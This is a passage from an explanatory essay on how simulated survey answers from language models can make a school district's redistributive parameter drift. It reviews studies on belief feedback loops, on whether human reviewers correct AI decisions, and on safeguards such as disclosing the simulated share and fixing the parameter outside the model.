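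Whether this is a fault is partly a philosophical question, since people are entitled to change their minds after hearing a good argument. It is more troubling if the model only repeats the parents' own opinions back to them, slightly exaggerated. The arithmetic also assumes that parents never return to their earlier views. If their own experience moved them back toward those views, the drift would level off.

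Qiu and colleagues model the repetition itself. Several people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs and reports a combined belief, which each person treats as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence again and again. If there are N − 1 people, the AI trusts each of them to degree λ₁, and they trust it to degree λ₂, the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

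$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The proof concerns questions with a true answer, such as how many pupils tutoring helps. A distributive parameter may have no true value, but people could still mistake an echo of their own views for independent agreement.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics from Reddit. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four. But GPT-4.1 Nano, a small 2025 model, played both the people and the authority. Simulated respondents tend to disagree little with one another, so their convergence is weak evidence of how the public would react.

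The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers examined about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and can't say what caused the drops. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users came to agree.

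### Do people correct an AI's redistribution?

People could still interrupt the loop by overruling decisions they find unfair. Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, tests this with a version of the spectator experiment in which the spectator is either a person or an AI. A human reviewer then sees the decision, knows which kind of spectator made it, and can pay a small fee to change it.

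In the first study, reviewers learned whether luck or performance had decided the original payments only if they paid the fee. Paoli had planned to use ChatGPT-5 as the AI spectator but switched to ChatGPT-4.1 just before the experiment began in October 2025. He reports that reviewers were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a person, and that their beliefs about how the AI made its decision didn't affect whether they intervened. The overall intervention rate was about 33 percent.

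Human and AI errors may need different treatment. Human spectators disagree with one another, so some of their mistakes cancel out. An AI that errs in the same direction every time leaves an error in the average unless reviewers correct it more often in one direction. If reviewers' corrections fed back into the parameter and removed a third of the shift b, the parameter in the illustration would still settle at 2.2 with nine-tenths of the answers simulated.

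Paoli registered a second study in August 2026. This time the 300 reviewers will know whether luck or performance decided the payments, and changing a decision will cost them 30 cents. Each reviewer will judge four kinds of decision from human spectators and the same four from AI spectators. The sample is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. Paoli doesn't name the AI model in the registration, which includes no results.

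Other experiments give less reason to rely on reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice 55 percent of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people reviewed decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers didn't reliably correct the algorithm's errors and may have made them worse, and their politics affected which errors they made. Paying them for accuracy or clarifying the instructions helped, but they still made more errors than the algorithm.

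These results apply best when a decision breaks an agreed rule. A reviewer who applies her own ε instead of the district's would count as making an error, but the district might need to know that she disagrees. It would find out only if it recorded her reasons and surveyed a wider sample.

### Safeguards

Collecting new answers from people is the most direct protection, but how many a developer needs depends on how she uses them. If she averages them with the simulated answers, the simulated share L in the illustration must be at most d/(b + d) to keep the parameter within d of people's. With a shift b of 0.2 and a tolerance d of 0.1, at least two-thirds of the answers must come from people.

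It is usually better to use the human answers to measure the shift and subtract it, as the bias-correction estimator does. But any shift she fails to remove can still build up. If she underestimates b by 0.02 each round, the parameter at L = 0.9 settles 0.18 too high. She therefore needs to measure the shift again with new people each round, because last year's correction may be wrong for this year's model.

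Nobody can apply these corrections unless the simulated share is disclosed, though disclosure alone doesn't change the parameter. The most useful disclosure would name the model and version and mark each simulated answer, so that later researchers could exclude them. Disclosure works less well for web text, whose authors often don't say whether a chatbot helped them. It also fails when survey participants secretly ask a chatbot what to answer, because the developer would count those answers as human.

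Fixing the parameter outside the model removes the model's most direct influence on the allocation. A school board could survey parents, debate the result, vote for an ε of 1 and have ordinary software apply the formula. Retraining the model would then not change the number. Parents would also have a political standing that they lack in a simulated survey. The language model could still influence the allocation if it estimated how much each pupil would gain from tutoring, so the district would have to check those estimates separately. Writing the number into a chatbot's instructions would be a weaker safeguard, because the leaderboard experiments show how easily a prompt can change the balance.

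A fixed number can also become outdated, which is the reason to re-estimate it periodically, but re-estimation protects people only if their own answers determine the new value. Re-estimating from mostly simulated answers is the loop that makes the parameter drift, so doing it more often speeds up the drift. At L = 0.9, a developer who re-estimated monthly would complete ten rounds in under a year, enough to move the parameter from 1 to 2.17.

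Even a survey answered only by humans can't separate parents' own views from the effect of the chatbot's advice. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments that alter what chatbots tell people. A district could similarly withhold the advice from a random group of parents before each survey. If those parents gave a lower ε than the others, the board would know how much the advice had raised parents' answers, and could decide whether reasons or only repetition had persuaded them.
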